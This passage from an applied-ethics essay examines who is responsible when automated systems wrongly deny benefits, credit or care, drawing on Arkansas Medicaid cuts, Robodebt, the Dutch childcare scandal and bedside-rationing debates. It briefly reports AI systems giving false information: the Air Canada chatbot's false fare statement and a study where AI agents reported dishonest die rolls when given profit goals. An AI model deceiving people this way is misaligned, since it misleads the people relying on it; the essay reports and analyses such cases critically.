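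In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas agreed with the plaintiff that the state hadn't given her proper notice, but rejected her claim that it had no ascertainable standards for awarding care. The state had to restore her hours of care until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the cut. The ruling rightly places the main duty on the agency, which chose the algorithm and was the only party that could find out what it had done. The nurses' duty was to pass on what they knew and admit what they didn't know.

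They could also avoid telling someone whose condition hadn't changed, "You need less help than last year." That explanation would have been tempting but false. The algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, acknowledged in a news report copied in the AI Incident Database that it wasn't designed to calculate how many hours of care people need. The messenger could truthfully have said, "The state gives people in your group 35 hours."

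The nurses recorded the answers as well as passing on the decisions, so they were more than messengers. The same news report describes an assessor who marked a double amputee as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. That assessor is responsible for the entry, whatever the algorithm then did with it. Arkansas divided the work further in 2019. *Elder v. Putnam*, a later federal case, describes the new system, in which a contractor's nurse asks the questions, an algorithm sorts the answers, and a nurse at the state agency, who may never have met the recipient, sends out the notice.

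The Court of Justice of the European Union has since described what an adequate explanation of an automated decision contains. An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", according to the court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

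The court held that she was entitled to know which of her data the company had used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The shop assistant who turned her away has none of these duties, and could hardly have explained the score if the assistant had seen only "declined".

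American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. The regulation's official commentary requires the actual reasons, even when the applicant may not see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor, such as the age of a car, counted against the applicant.

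A specific reason can expose a mistake. The agent in the disability office told the claimant that she hadn't met the walking test. The agent believed this, but it was false. If the agent had said, "Our record shows that you can walk 200 metres, and the limit is 50," she would have known at once that the record was wrong. The agent would also have been reporting what was in the record without vouching for it. If the agent's screen doesn't show the figure, the agent should say so and ask someone who can find it.

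### Appeals and patterns of error

Often the most useful thing a messenger can tell someone is how to appeal, especially if the deadline is short. Claimants in Nevada have 11 days to appeal from the date the department posts its decision. In Arkansas, according to Legal Aid's guide, recipients had 30 days to appeal, but to keep their existing hours until the hearing, they had to appeal within 10 days of receiving the notice. If they then lost, they would owe the state for the extra care. A nurse who couldn't restore any hours could still explain the 10-day limit and the risk of a bill.

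But the nurse shouldn't promise that an appeal will work. De Liban said that 196 people appealed at one stage before the federal ruling and only nine won. A calculation that nobody can explain is difficult to argue against. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports a later lawsuit alleging that the state's notices under the replacement system again failed to explain the cuts.

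Messengers may also notice errors first, because they hear from the people affected, while the reviewer sees one plausible figure after another. One caller who says the office has her walking distance wrong may be mistaken, but if five callers say so in a week, and each figure is exactly ten times what the doctor wrote, the software is almost certainly misreading the reports. An agent who notices this should tell a manager, preferably in writing, with the case numbers. If the manager does nothing, the agent may have to go to someone more senior or to an outside regulator. Internal complaints from staff did not stop Robodebt, Australia's unlawful scheme for recovering welfare debts.

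### When to refuse

Refusing to pass on a denial can harm the person it is supposed to help. If the agent knows that the claim was wrongly denied and won't discuss it, the claimant still has no benefit and now has no explanation either. The agent would do better to tell her about the denial, say that it looks mistaken, and help her appeal. Refusing makes more sense for the caseworker who sends notices, if a cut can't begin until the notice goes out. Even then, holding back the notice helps only if the computer won't cut the payment anyway.

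An agent can also refuse to make a particular false statement, such as telling callers that a doctor checked their claims when no doctor did. Refusing takes nothing from the claimants, and the agent does not have to decide whether the benefit system is just. An agent who gives in because they could be fired for refusing is still lying, but has a partial excuse.

Leaving the job is harder to judge, because someone else will probably take it. Williams discussed a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), in which George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. He objects to the research, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. If only the results matter, George should accept. Williams thinks this reasoning leaves out George's special responsibility for his own actions. He also thinks people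 can't be expected to set aside their deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

An agent often does more good by staying than by resigning. Suppose five people whose reports were misread ring each day. Four of them appeal after speaking to this agent, but only one would appeal after speaking to a replacement who just read out the script. If the agent resigned, three fewer people would appeal each day. But if the office starts monitoring calls and forbids agents to mention appeals, an agent who obeys will do no more good than the replacement. The main reason to stay is then the salary, and the agent is helping to hide a remedy from people who need it.

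If someone else would do the same, the agent has reason to think that resigning won't help. But this doesn't show that the agent may join in, as Kutz's airmen illustrate. The argument is also less convincing when agents act together, because an office that can replace one agent within a week would struggle to replace forty who all refused to conceal the right to appeal.

A messenger may also be unsure whether the denials are wrong. The Arkansas nurses could see that the cuts were severe, but in early 2016 they had little reason to think them unlawful. The state's Supreme Court later upheld a temporary order against the cuts (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*), and in May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm until it adopted proper rules. Associated Press (2018) reported his finding that the state hadn't given the public adequate notice before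 introducing it. A nurse who carried on in the first few months did nothing wrong if she told recipients the truth and reported the cases that made no sense. She would not have that defence if she knew about the software errors and still assured people that their hours were correct.

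## How responsibility is shared between reviewers, designers and institutions

The telephone agent may be to blame for what they told the claimant, and the reviewer for approving the refusal without checking it. But a manager set the quota of 120 cases a day, a ministry team wrote the specification, and a software company sold a system that misreads poor scans. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed.

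### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Blaming whoever is nearest may punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, but he thinks officials remain personally responsible for what they contribute, provided they helped to cause the outcome and didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion.

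These are roughly the conditions that applied to the reviewer. Thompson mainly adds that some common excuses are weak. If a reviewer is excused because someone else would have approved the refusal, that other person is excused for the same reason, and so on until nobody is responsible. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that they didn't choose the options, but they are still responsible for the option they took.

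A manager can be responsible for a mistake without having foreseen that particular one. If an office rewards speed, any competent manager should expect staff to skip checks. Thompson also recommends describing the harm precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused the hardship of disabled claimants, but an investigator can probably find the person at the software company who decided how much to test the system on poor scans.

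Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks for declining to judge individual officials. The commissioners wrote that "information was not shared", which doesn't identify whose job needs to change. One of the co-chairs later explained that listing bad actors would have broken up the commission. That may be true, but it is a reason to appoint less political investigators.

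Thompson admits that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the total may seem too small for the harm. At the disability office, a tester skipped an afternoon's work, a manager ignored an email, and hundreds of disabled people lost their income. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The disability office looks more like fragmented responsibility. The tester is responsible for the missing test and the manager for the quota, though neither is responsible for everything that followed.

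### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Blaming a manager for a wrongly denied benefit does not necessarily reduce the reviewer's share of the blame. Compensation is different because it is a fixed sum. If the claimant lost six months' benefit and the office repays four, the software company has only two months' benefit left to pay.

But suppose the manager knew that the software misread poor scans, warned the reviewers, and did nothing else. A reviewer with half an hour for the case ignored the warning and approved the refusal. The reviewer's conduct would be no better if we then learned that the minister had known too. Two people can both be fully to blame for a wrong if each had the knowledge and the power to prevent it.

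The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing responsibility for an outcome among the people who produce it can be badly misleading. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Three are on their way, and someone else will be the fourth if you aren't. You could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If you go elsewhere, all 110 people live, but if you join the platform, the ten die. Yet if each rescuer counts as saving a quarter of the miners, you should join the platform, because 25 is more than ten.

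A manager can still reduce the reviewer's blame, for example by hiding the problem with poor scans or setting an impossible quota, because the reviewer then has less knowledge or control. This is true even if nobody ever identifies the manager.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 with learning machines in mind. In the passage that Oimann and Tollon quote, he describes cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Engineers choose the rules of ordinary software, but when they build a learning system they choose a procedure for finding rules in data, and they may be unable to predict what it will find.

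Suppose a lender's system learns from past loans that people who apply at three in the morning often default, and refuses a nurse who applied during her night shift. No one at the lender chose that rule or knew about it. The system isn't a moral agent, so it seems nobody is to blame.

People usually reply that somebody was negligent earlier. A designer let the system use the time of application without asking what it might be a proxy for. A purchasing manager never asked how the system treated shift workers, and a supervisor didn't check whom it was refusing. They couldn't have foreseen that this nurse would be refused, but they could have foreseen that a system searching for patterns would find some unfair ones. Negligence is even easier to show in the case of the misread medical report, because software companies have known for decades that poor scans produce errors.

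This reply works in most cases of automated denial, since institutions usually have time to test a system and can recheck its decisions afterwards. It fails when everyone takes reasonable care and a rare error still occurs. Some philosophers would call that an accident, and a few think such gaps in responsibility can be welcome. The institution should still pay for the damage and explain what happened.

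### The moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap leaves nobody to blame, but too much blame can also fall on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, and so protect the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

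Much of her evidence comes from aviation. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), which she wrote with Tim Hwang, traces the history of autopilots in American law and finds that responsibility mostly stayed with pilots even as machines took over more of the flying. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the plane stalled.

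Public accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish doesn't deny them, but points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. The French investigators found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low to be valid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back.

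The safety driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash in March 2018 is a harder case. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. It misclassified her for 4.1 of those seconds, because Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise jaywalkers, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at her phone. She was to blame for looking away, but she was also a crumple zone, because prosecutors charged her and not the company. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability fell on her too, but this overlooks the settlement Uber reached with the victim's relatives within weeks.

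A nominal reviewer can let a benefit office blame an employee for its software's mistakes. When the software misreads a claimant's scanned document and the claim is refused, the office's record shows that a named employee approved the refusal. When a journalist asks about it, the office apologises for a "human error" and sends the employee on a course. The software goes on misreading scans because the office has officially attributed the mistake to the employee.

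Montgomery (2026) argues in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that institutions blame either the software or the people who use it, depending on which costs them less. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own false statement about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argues instead that the employers make the decisions. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none, is suing the company. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed his case to proceed.

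Workday's argument has some merit, because an employer who reads every application does decide. Whether it is true depends on what employers' staff do with the software's output, and a log of approvals isn't enough to establish that. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, thinks genuine review is unlikely, because an institution with enough staff to justify every decision wouldn't need the machine. That is too strong, because checking a decision can take much less time than making it. Finding one number in a short report takes a minute, while assessing a disability claim from scratch could take an hour. But Clyde is right that institutions which automate to save labour will want to spend as little as possible on review.

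### Does closer involvement make responsibility harder to trace?

Chiodo and colleagues think that giving the reviewer a larger part in the decision would solve one problem and create another. They classify arrangements by how much a person's input can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process continue or stop it, as when a driver accepts or rejects the single route offered by a route planner. In "endpoint action", the computer does its work and a person then settles the result, as when the driver chooses from several routes. In "involved interaction", the person and the computer go back and forth, as when the driver works out with the planner where and when to travel.

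Some argue that a trade-off is unavoidable when a computer asks a person questions. Each question reveals something about what the computer is doing, so more exchanges make the result easier to explain. But more exchanges also make it harder to tell whose contribution led to a failure, even if the office has recorded them all.

Involving a reviewer more closely in a decision may make responsibility harder to trace in some work, but this is much less plausible as a general rule. If a caseworker and a language model spend half an hour revising a decision together, the transcript may show every step without showing which of them led to the refusal. But if a disability reviewer had to enter the walking distance from the doctor's report before seeing the software's figure, and a second officer settled any disagreement, the reviewer would be more involved, the result would be easier to explain,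 and the record would show exactly who had read what.

Poland's job centres are another counterexample. Counsellors gave most of the answers used to produce each profile, but anyone with the scoring formula could have changed one answer and checked whether the profile changed. Responsibility becomes hard to trace when nobody can rerun the decision. This may happen whether the decision involved many exchanges or none.

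The trade-off also concerns who caused the result, which is only part of deciding who is to blame. Trivial monitoring makes it very easy to identify the person who clicked "continue", and this makes that person a convenient crumple zone. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn about this danger.

One proposal for cases in which nobody can trace the cause is to learn from British asbestos law. Some workers developed a fatal cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable only in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament reversed this for the same cancer in the Compensation Act 2006, which let a victim recover the full amount from any one employer and left the employers to divide the bill. Parliament's version would be better for someone wrongly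 refused a benefit, because she shouldn't have to work out how much the software company owes her.

### Experiments on passing the blame

Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can escape blame by handing an unkind choice to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), they put participants in groups of four. One player could either give everyone five points or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also let the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay to take points away from the rest of the group.

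When the first player made the unfair choice himself, he received most of the punishment. When he delegated the choice and the second player chose unfairly, the second player received most of it. First players also delegated more often when they could be punished, so many of them seem to have expected this. It was reasonable to blame the second player, who was free to choose the fair split. A nominal reviewer lacks that freedom but may be blamed in the same way, because outsiders see only who approved the decision.

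Later experiments replaced the second player with a machine. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company responsible. They saw less prejudice in the algorithm, which is fair, but this is a poor reason to excuse the company that used it.

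Delegating also makes it easier to do wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 5 per cent cheated when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with more than 80 per cent when an AI system did the reporting and they could give it a general goal, such as maximising profit, without having to tell it to lie.

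People blame a machine less when there is also a person to blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both did, people blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same position. If the same is true in benefit offices, adding a reviewer would protect the software's reputation even when both were equally at fault. These experiments don't show who deserves blame, but they suggest that an institution shouldn't rely on public anger to identify the right person.

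### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded that people repay benefits it said they had not been entitled to. A computer compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the annual income on their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the computer spread the annual income evenly across the period of employment, which could be the whole year.

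Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. If the system spread her 26,000 dollars over 26 fortnights, she would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and so would seem to owe money. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

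Officers had previously checked about 20,000 of these mismatches a year by reading the file, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme removed most of this work to save money. The department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters and told compliance officers to send people online. The scheme had no reviewer to serve as a crumple zone and take the blame for its errors. Recipients had to find payslips up to five years old or accept the debt.

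According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour*, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told her superiors in 2016 that the Robodebt scheme's debts were inaccurate. She kept objecting in 2017. "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers", she said, according to the department's *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Nobody heeded her warnings, the Canberra Times reported, and she retired in mid-2017, more than two years before the scheme ended.

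Taylor couldn't stop the scheme, but she used the power she had by telling people who could. Others may have known as much as she did. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, describes anonymous submissions claiming that frontline staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. Anonymous claims made after the event are weak evidence. If they are true, those who kept quiet share some blame, though much less than the officials who had read the legal advice. The social services department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging.

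The later findings were mostly about officials who designed or defended the scheme. Australia's anti-corruption commission, NACC (2026), investigated six people the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of another department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. NACC referred neither for prosecution because, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there wasn't enough admissible evidence.

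The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Someone cleared of corruption may still be responsible, because the commission was asking whether particular acts were corrupt. Thompson would also ask whether a competent minister should have made further enquiries.

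A separate disciplinary inquiry used a wider test that included lack of care. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), 12 of the 16 people referred had breached the public service's code of conduct, 97 times between them. Only the four who still worked in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. Several others had resigned or retired. Whether someone was sanctioned therefore depended partly on whether they had stayed in the job, which is unrelated to how much they were to blame.

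The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme seems to have regarded frontline staff mainly as people whose warnings the department should have heard. Its *Report* (2023) recommends consulting them genuinely about new programmes and giving them a way to report problems, with managers required to respond.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

In the Netherlands, officials did take part in individual cases. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay childcare benefit. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a parent who could prove she had paid all but a small part of her childcare costs might still have to return the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

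From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the system treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and gave officials no reason for a high score. A reviewer who knows only that an application scored high can't check whether the score is reasonable, and is likely to start looking for evidence of fraud.

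In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee blamed the scandal on ministers and senior officials, but also on Parliament for passing a harsh law and on the administrative courts for upholding the tax authority's strict reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. Mark Rutte's party won, and he remained prime minister until 2024. Thompson had observed that leaders who "take responsibility" in this way usually suffer little for it, and that the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity.

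In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly towards a group of about 300 parents and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. She later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

The officials who handled the cases had more control than Robodebt's telephone staff, so they bear more responsibility. They have a partial excuse for applying the all-or-nothing rule, since an official could reasonably accept a reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. But no court had told them to disregard the papers that parents sent in. Many parents described sending the same documents repeatedly and being told that something was missing. An official who had the receipts and the time to read them, but still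 recorded that the parent had supplied no proof, was personally to blame, however much blame the ministers also deserved.

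## What the ethics of rationing says about who may refuse care

Unlike the Dutch officials who turned away parents with proven childcare costs, health services often have a good reason to refuse treatment that would help a patient, because they lack the money, staff or equipment to give everyone the best possible care. Withholding a beneficial service because resources are limited is called rationing, and doctors and philosophers have argued for about fifty years over who may do it.

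Rationing happens at several levels. A government sets a health budget and decides what public insurance covers, a hospital decides how many scanners to buy, and a doctor decides what to offer the patient in the room. In *Context and scale*, Tilburt and Sulmasy (2017) call the large-scale decisions "macro" and decisions about one person "micro". They also distinguish ordinary decisions, such as whether to order a scan for a headache, from emergencies in which something irreplaceable runs short, such as intensive-care beds in a disaster. The dispute is about ordinary care, since hardly anyone denies that doctors may have to choose between patients in an emergency.

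Oregon began rationing openly at the macro level in the early 1990s. Rand and Persad (2019), in *Are Medicaid Closed Formularies Unethical?*, describe how planners for the state's Medicaid programme ranked medical services in order to cut costs and cover more people. The first list relied on cost-effectiveness alone and put some minor ailments above life-threatening conditions. The public found this unacceptable, and the planners revised the list after public consultation.

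### Three conditions for bedside rationing

Doctors call rationing at the level of the single patient "bedside rationing". Ubel and Goold (1997), in *Recognizing bedside rationing*, give three conditions for it. The doctor must:

1. withhold, withdraw or not recommend something that he or she judges to be medically best for the patient;
2. do so mainly for the financial benefit of someone else, such as an insurer, society or the doctor;
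3. control whether the patient gets it.

In *Identifying Bedside Rationing*, Rhee (2011) retells a clear case of such rationing. An emergency doctor treats a heart attack with a clot-dissolving drug, although another drug works slightly better. The better drug costs ten times as much, and the doctor thinks the extra benefit isn't worth the money.

The third condition matters most for reviewers and messengers. Ubel (2002), in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, imagines a doctor who rations by prescribing a cheap drug for acid reflux to save society money, knowing that an expensive one would probably work better. But if the patient's health plan requires doctors to try the cheap drug first, the people who run the plan are rationing, not the doctor.

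By this test, someone who only applies or reports a binding rule does not ration. So neither the telephone agent in the disability office nor a reviewer who refuses a claimant because she can walk 20 metres when the limit is 10 metres is rationing. Parliament did the rationing when it lowered the limit to save money.

People who don't ration can still be at fault. The reviewer who approved the misread refusal wasn't trying to save money, but may deserve blame for not opening the report. If the former employees' account is right, Cigna's doctors could have approved payment but never opened the files. They therefore formed no judgment about what was best for each patient and, strictly speaking, don't meet the first condition. That hardly excuses them, because a doctor who rations has at least considered what the patient will lose.

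Control also comes in degrees. *Physicians often ration care without realizing it*, a 1997 trade-press article, describes a health plan that covers allergy drugs but not injections that would probably help more. A doctor who mentions only the drugs is rationing, even though the plan's managers decided what to cover. The doctor is not rationing if he or she mentions both and the patient chooses the drugs. Goold warns in the same article that doctors can't excuse themselves just by saying that the plan decides.

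In another of Ubel and Goold's cases, a county hospital has no MRI scanner and sets aside money for six patients a year to have scans elsewhere. A neurologist sees a patient with only a weak case for a scan. To save the place for someone who may need it more, the neurologist tells the patient a scan is unnecessary. Rhee counts this as rationing, because the neurologist didn't cause the shortage but does decide who gets a scan. Rhee adds that the neurologist should have told the patient the scan was unavailable. A messenger should likewise say "the plan doesn't pay for this" instead of "you don't need it".

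### Loyalty to the patient or stewardship

Norman Levinsky, a professor of medicine in Boston, wrote in 1984 that doctors must do everything they believe may help each patient, "without regard to cost". Ubel disagrees with this view but explains its appeal. Patients know less than their doctors, depend on them for drugs and procedures, and have a great deal to lose. A car mechanic also knows more than the customer, but less is at stake, so the mechanic owes honesty rather than loyalty. Patients who suspect their doctor is saving money on them may also stop describing their symptoms frankly. Tilburt and Sulmasy report that Edmund Pellegrino likewise put a doctor's duty to the patient before the duty to society.

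On the other side, the philosopher Haavi Morreim argued that society entrusts doctors with scarce resources and that they should act as stewards of them. In 1995 Ubel and Robert Arnold defended bedside rationing, provided that doctors withhold only care of marginal benefit. In their example, given in Witlen's *Physicians' Role in Cost Containment* (2003), a doctor may order a test that detects 90 per cent of cases of a disease instead of a much more expensive one that detects 91 per cent. The benefit withheld is small but real, since the expensive test would find ten more cases among 1,000 people with the disease.

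Ubel and Arnold accept such losses because they think the alternatives are worse. If doctors never ration, insurers can control costs only with elaborate rules, which will harm patients whose conditions the rule-makers didn't foresee. Doctors also find ways around rules. At one institution where Ubel worked, every prescription for the expensive reflux drug needed a gastroenterologist's approval. The gastroenterologists grew so tired of the calls that they told colleagues to just write down that a gastroenterologist had approved it. The review became nominal, which in this case, unusually, favoured the patient.

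Some of Ubel's other examples are less convincing. He complains about staff who ordered MRI scans for new shoulder pain without asking a radiologist whether a scan was appropriate. A reply in the same journal, *Cutting Healthcare Costs without Rationing at the Bedside*, objects that wasteful care calls for educating doctors, not rationing. That seems right, because withholding a useless scan isn't rationing by Ubel's own definition.

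Discretion can also lead to inconsistent care and prejudice. In 1992, Daniel Sulmasy called bedside rationing "arbitrary and inherently inequitable", objecting that two patients with the same condition could receive different care because their doctors set different limits. *Who Should Ration?* (Rosoff 2017) discusses Mr. J, a homeless 58-year-old black man with kidney failure, who visits an emergency department up to ten times a week in winter and gets most of his dialysis at the hospital. His doctors want to stop the dialysis because they think it wastes resources. Rosoff doubts that they would talk so openly about a wealthy white patient, and notes that hospitals devote as much effort to patients whose cancer drugs give them a few more months.

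A formula can reduce this kind of prejudice. American transplant doctors used to argue that their own patients' cases were urgent, and there were significant racial disparities in who received livers. The MELD score replaced much of this advocacy with a number calculated from blood tests. Rosoff says it nearly eliminated subjective discrimination. This is a good argument for letting a formula settle some decisions, but it depends on what goes into the formula. MELD measures how ill the patient is, whereas the Dutch childcare system counted foreign nationality as a risk, although nationality has nothing to do with whether a parent paid the nursery.

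A claimant depends on a reviewer as a patient depends on a doctor, but the reviewer owes her impartiality rather than advocacy. Stewardship gives the reviewer little extra freedom. If a claimant meets the walking test and the reviewer refuses her because the office is over budget, the reviewer is taking a decision that belongs to Parliament. Where the rule leaves discretion, the reviewer may consider cost only if the rule allows it and the office says so openly.

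### What doctors tell their patients

Many doctors ration without telling the patient. For *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* (2021), de Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues surveyed hospital doctors in internal medicine. Of the 203 who completed the survey, 64 per cent had prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective but more expensive one was available. Among the 136 who answered a question about disclosure, 24 per cent never told the patient and 12 per cent always did. Yet 73 per cent of all respondents at least partly agreed that doctors should explain cost considerations when they withhold a treatment because it is too expensive. Only 18 per cent of the doctors invited took part, so the respondents may not be typical of Dutch doctors.

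*Bedside rationing by general practitioners* (Lauridsen, Norup and Rossel, 2008) surveyed 600 Danish GPs about hypothetical patients with high blood pressure or high cholesterol, and 330 answered. About 95 per cent thought a treatment's cost to the health system was relevant to the choice of drug, but only about half would tell the patient that they were weighing that cost against quality. At least 80 per cent would tell the patient if the patient had to pay the cost. The most common reason for not telling the patient was that the information wouldn't be useful to them.

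At most 53 per cent of the GPs would mention the most expensive treatments, which suggests that some were rationing, although thinking that cost is relevant doesn't prove that a GP withheld anything. The GPs' reason for staying silent is weak, because a patient who knows about a better drug can ask for it, offer to pay for it, or complain to whoever set the budget.

Survey results on rationing are hard to interpret because doctors disagree about what the word covers. Ubel and David Asch presented 1,000 American internists with a case in which a doctor offered a cheaper, less effective test for colon cancer to save society money. Twenty per cent thought this was inappropriate. When asked whether it was rationing, 40 per cent said yes, 40 per cent said no, and the rest didn't know.

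Scarcity is far more severe in Ethiopia's public hospitals. *A survey of Ethiopian physicians' experiences of bedside rationing* (Defaye, Desalegn and colleagues, 2015) had a response rate of 91 per cent from 640 doctors. Two-thirds of respondents had restricted one patient's treatment to give the resources to someone who could benefit more, and 54 per cent had seen patients die, in their judgment, because resources were short. More than 60 per cent said their hospital had no guidelines on whom to admit to intensive care. These doctors could often identify another patient who needed the bed, whereas a Danish GP who prescribes a cheaper blood-pressure pill usually can't say who benefits from the saving.

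When rationing is hidden, patients cannot appeal because no one tells them they have been refused care. An automated denial is usually easier to challenge because the applicant at least learns of it, even if the institution gives a false or empty reason.

### Accountability for reasonableness

In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way for health insurers to limit care legitimately. They called it accountability for reasonableness. The premise, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, is that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles for deciding who gets what. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which concerns a Ugandan hospital, gives the four conditions:

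- Publicity: the institution lets the public see its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevant reasons: the decisions rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in the light of what they say.
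- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

The neurologist who called the scan unnecessary failed the first condition. Oregon's planners did better when they changed a published list after the public objected. In 2017 Massachusetts asked to limit the drugs its Medicaid programme covered. It promised to cover at least one drug of each type and to have adequate evidence for every drug it covered. Rand and Persad point out that these aims can conflict, because some new types of drug are very expensive and have little evidence to support them. They think the state should have involved patients and the wider public in deciding what mattered most. The federal government rejected the request in 2018.

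A fair procedure can still lead to an unfair refusal. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the framework gives cost-effectiveness too large a role and is seriously unfair to individuals whose interests lose out to a group's. Suppose a committee refuses a drug to one patient dying of a rare disease and spends the money on slightly better hay-fever tablets for 10,000 people. Its decision might still look wrong even if it published its reasons and heard an appeal. *The ethical canary* adds that the second condition is indeterminate. People who disagree about the refusal may also disagree about which reasons are relevant to it.

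Daniels argues that when people can't agree on principles, "we need a fair process" to make such decisions legitimate (quoted in *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*). A legitimate decision can still be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares it to a verdict of "not guilty", which people can accept after a fair trial even if they think the defendant did it. The dying patient can likewise believe the committee was wrong while accepting that it had the authority to decide.

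This is a good answer to someone who expects a procedure to guarantee justice, but it doesn't justify a rule that no fair-minded person could accept, even if a committee adopted it openly.

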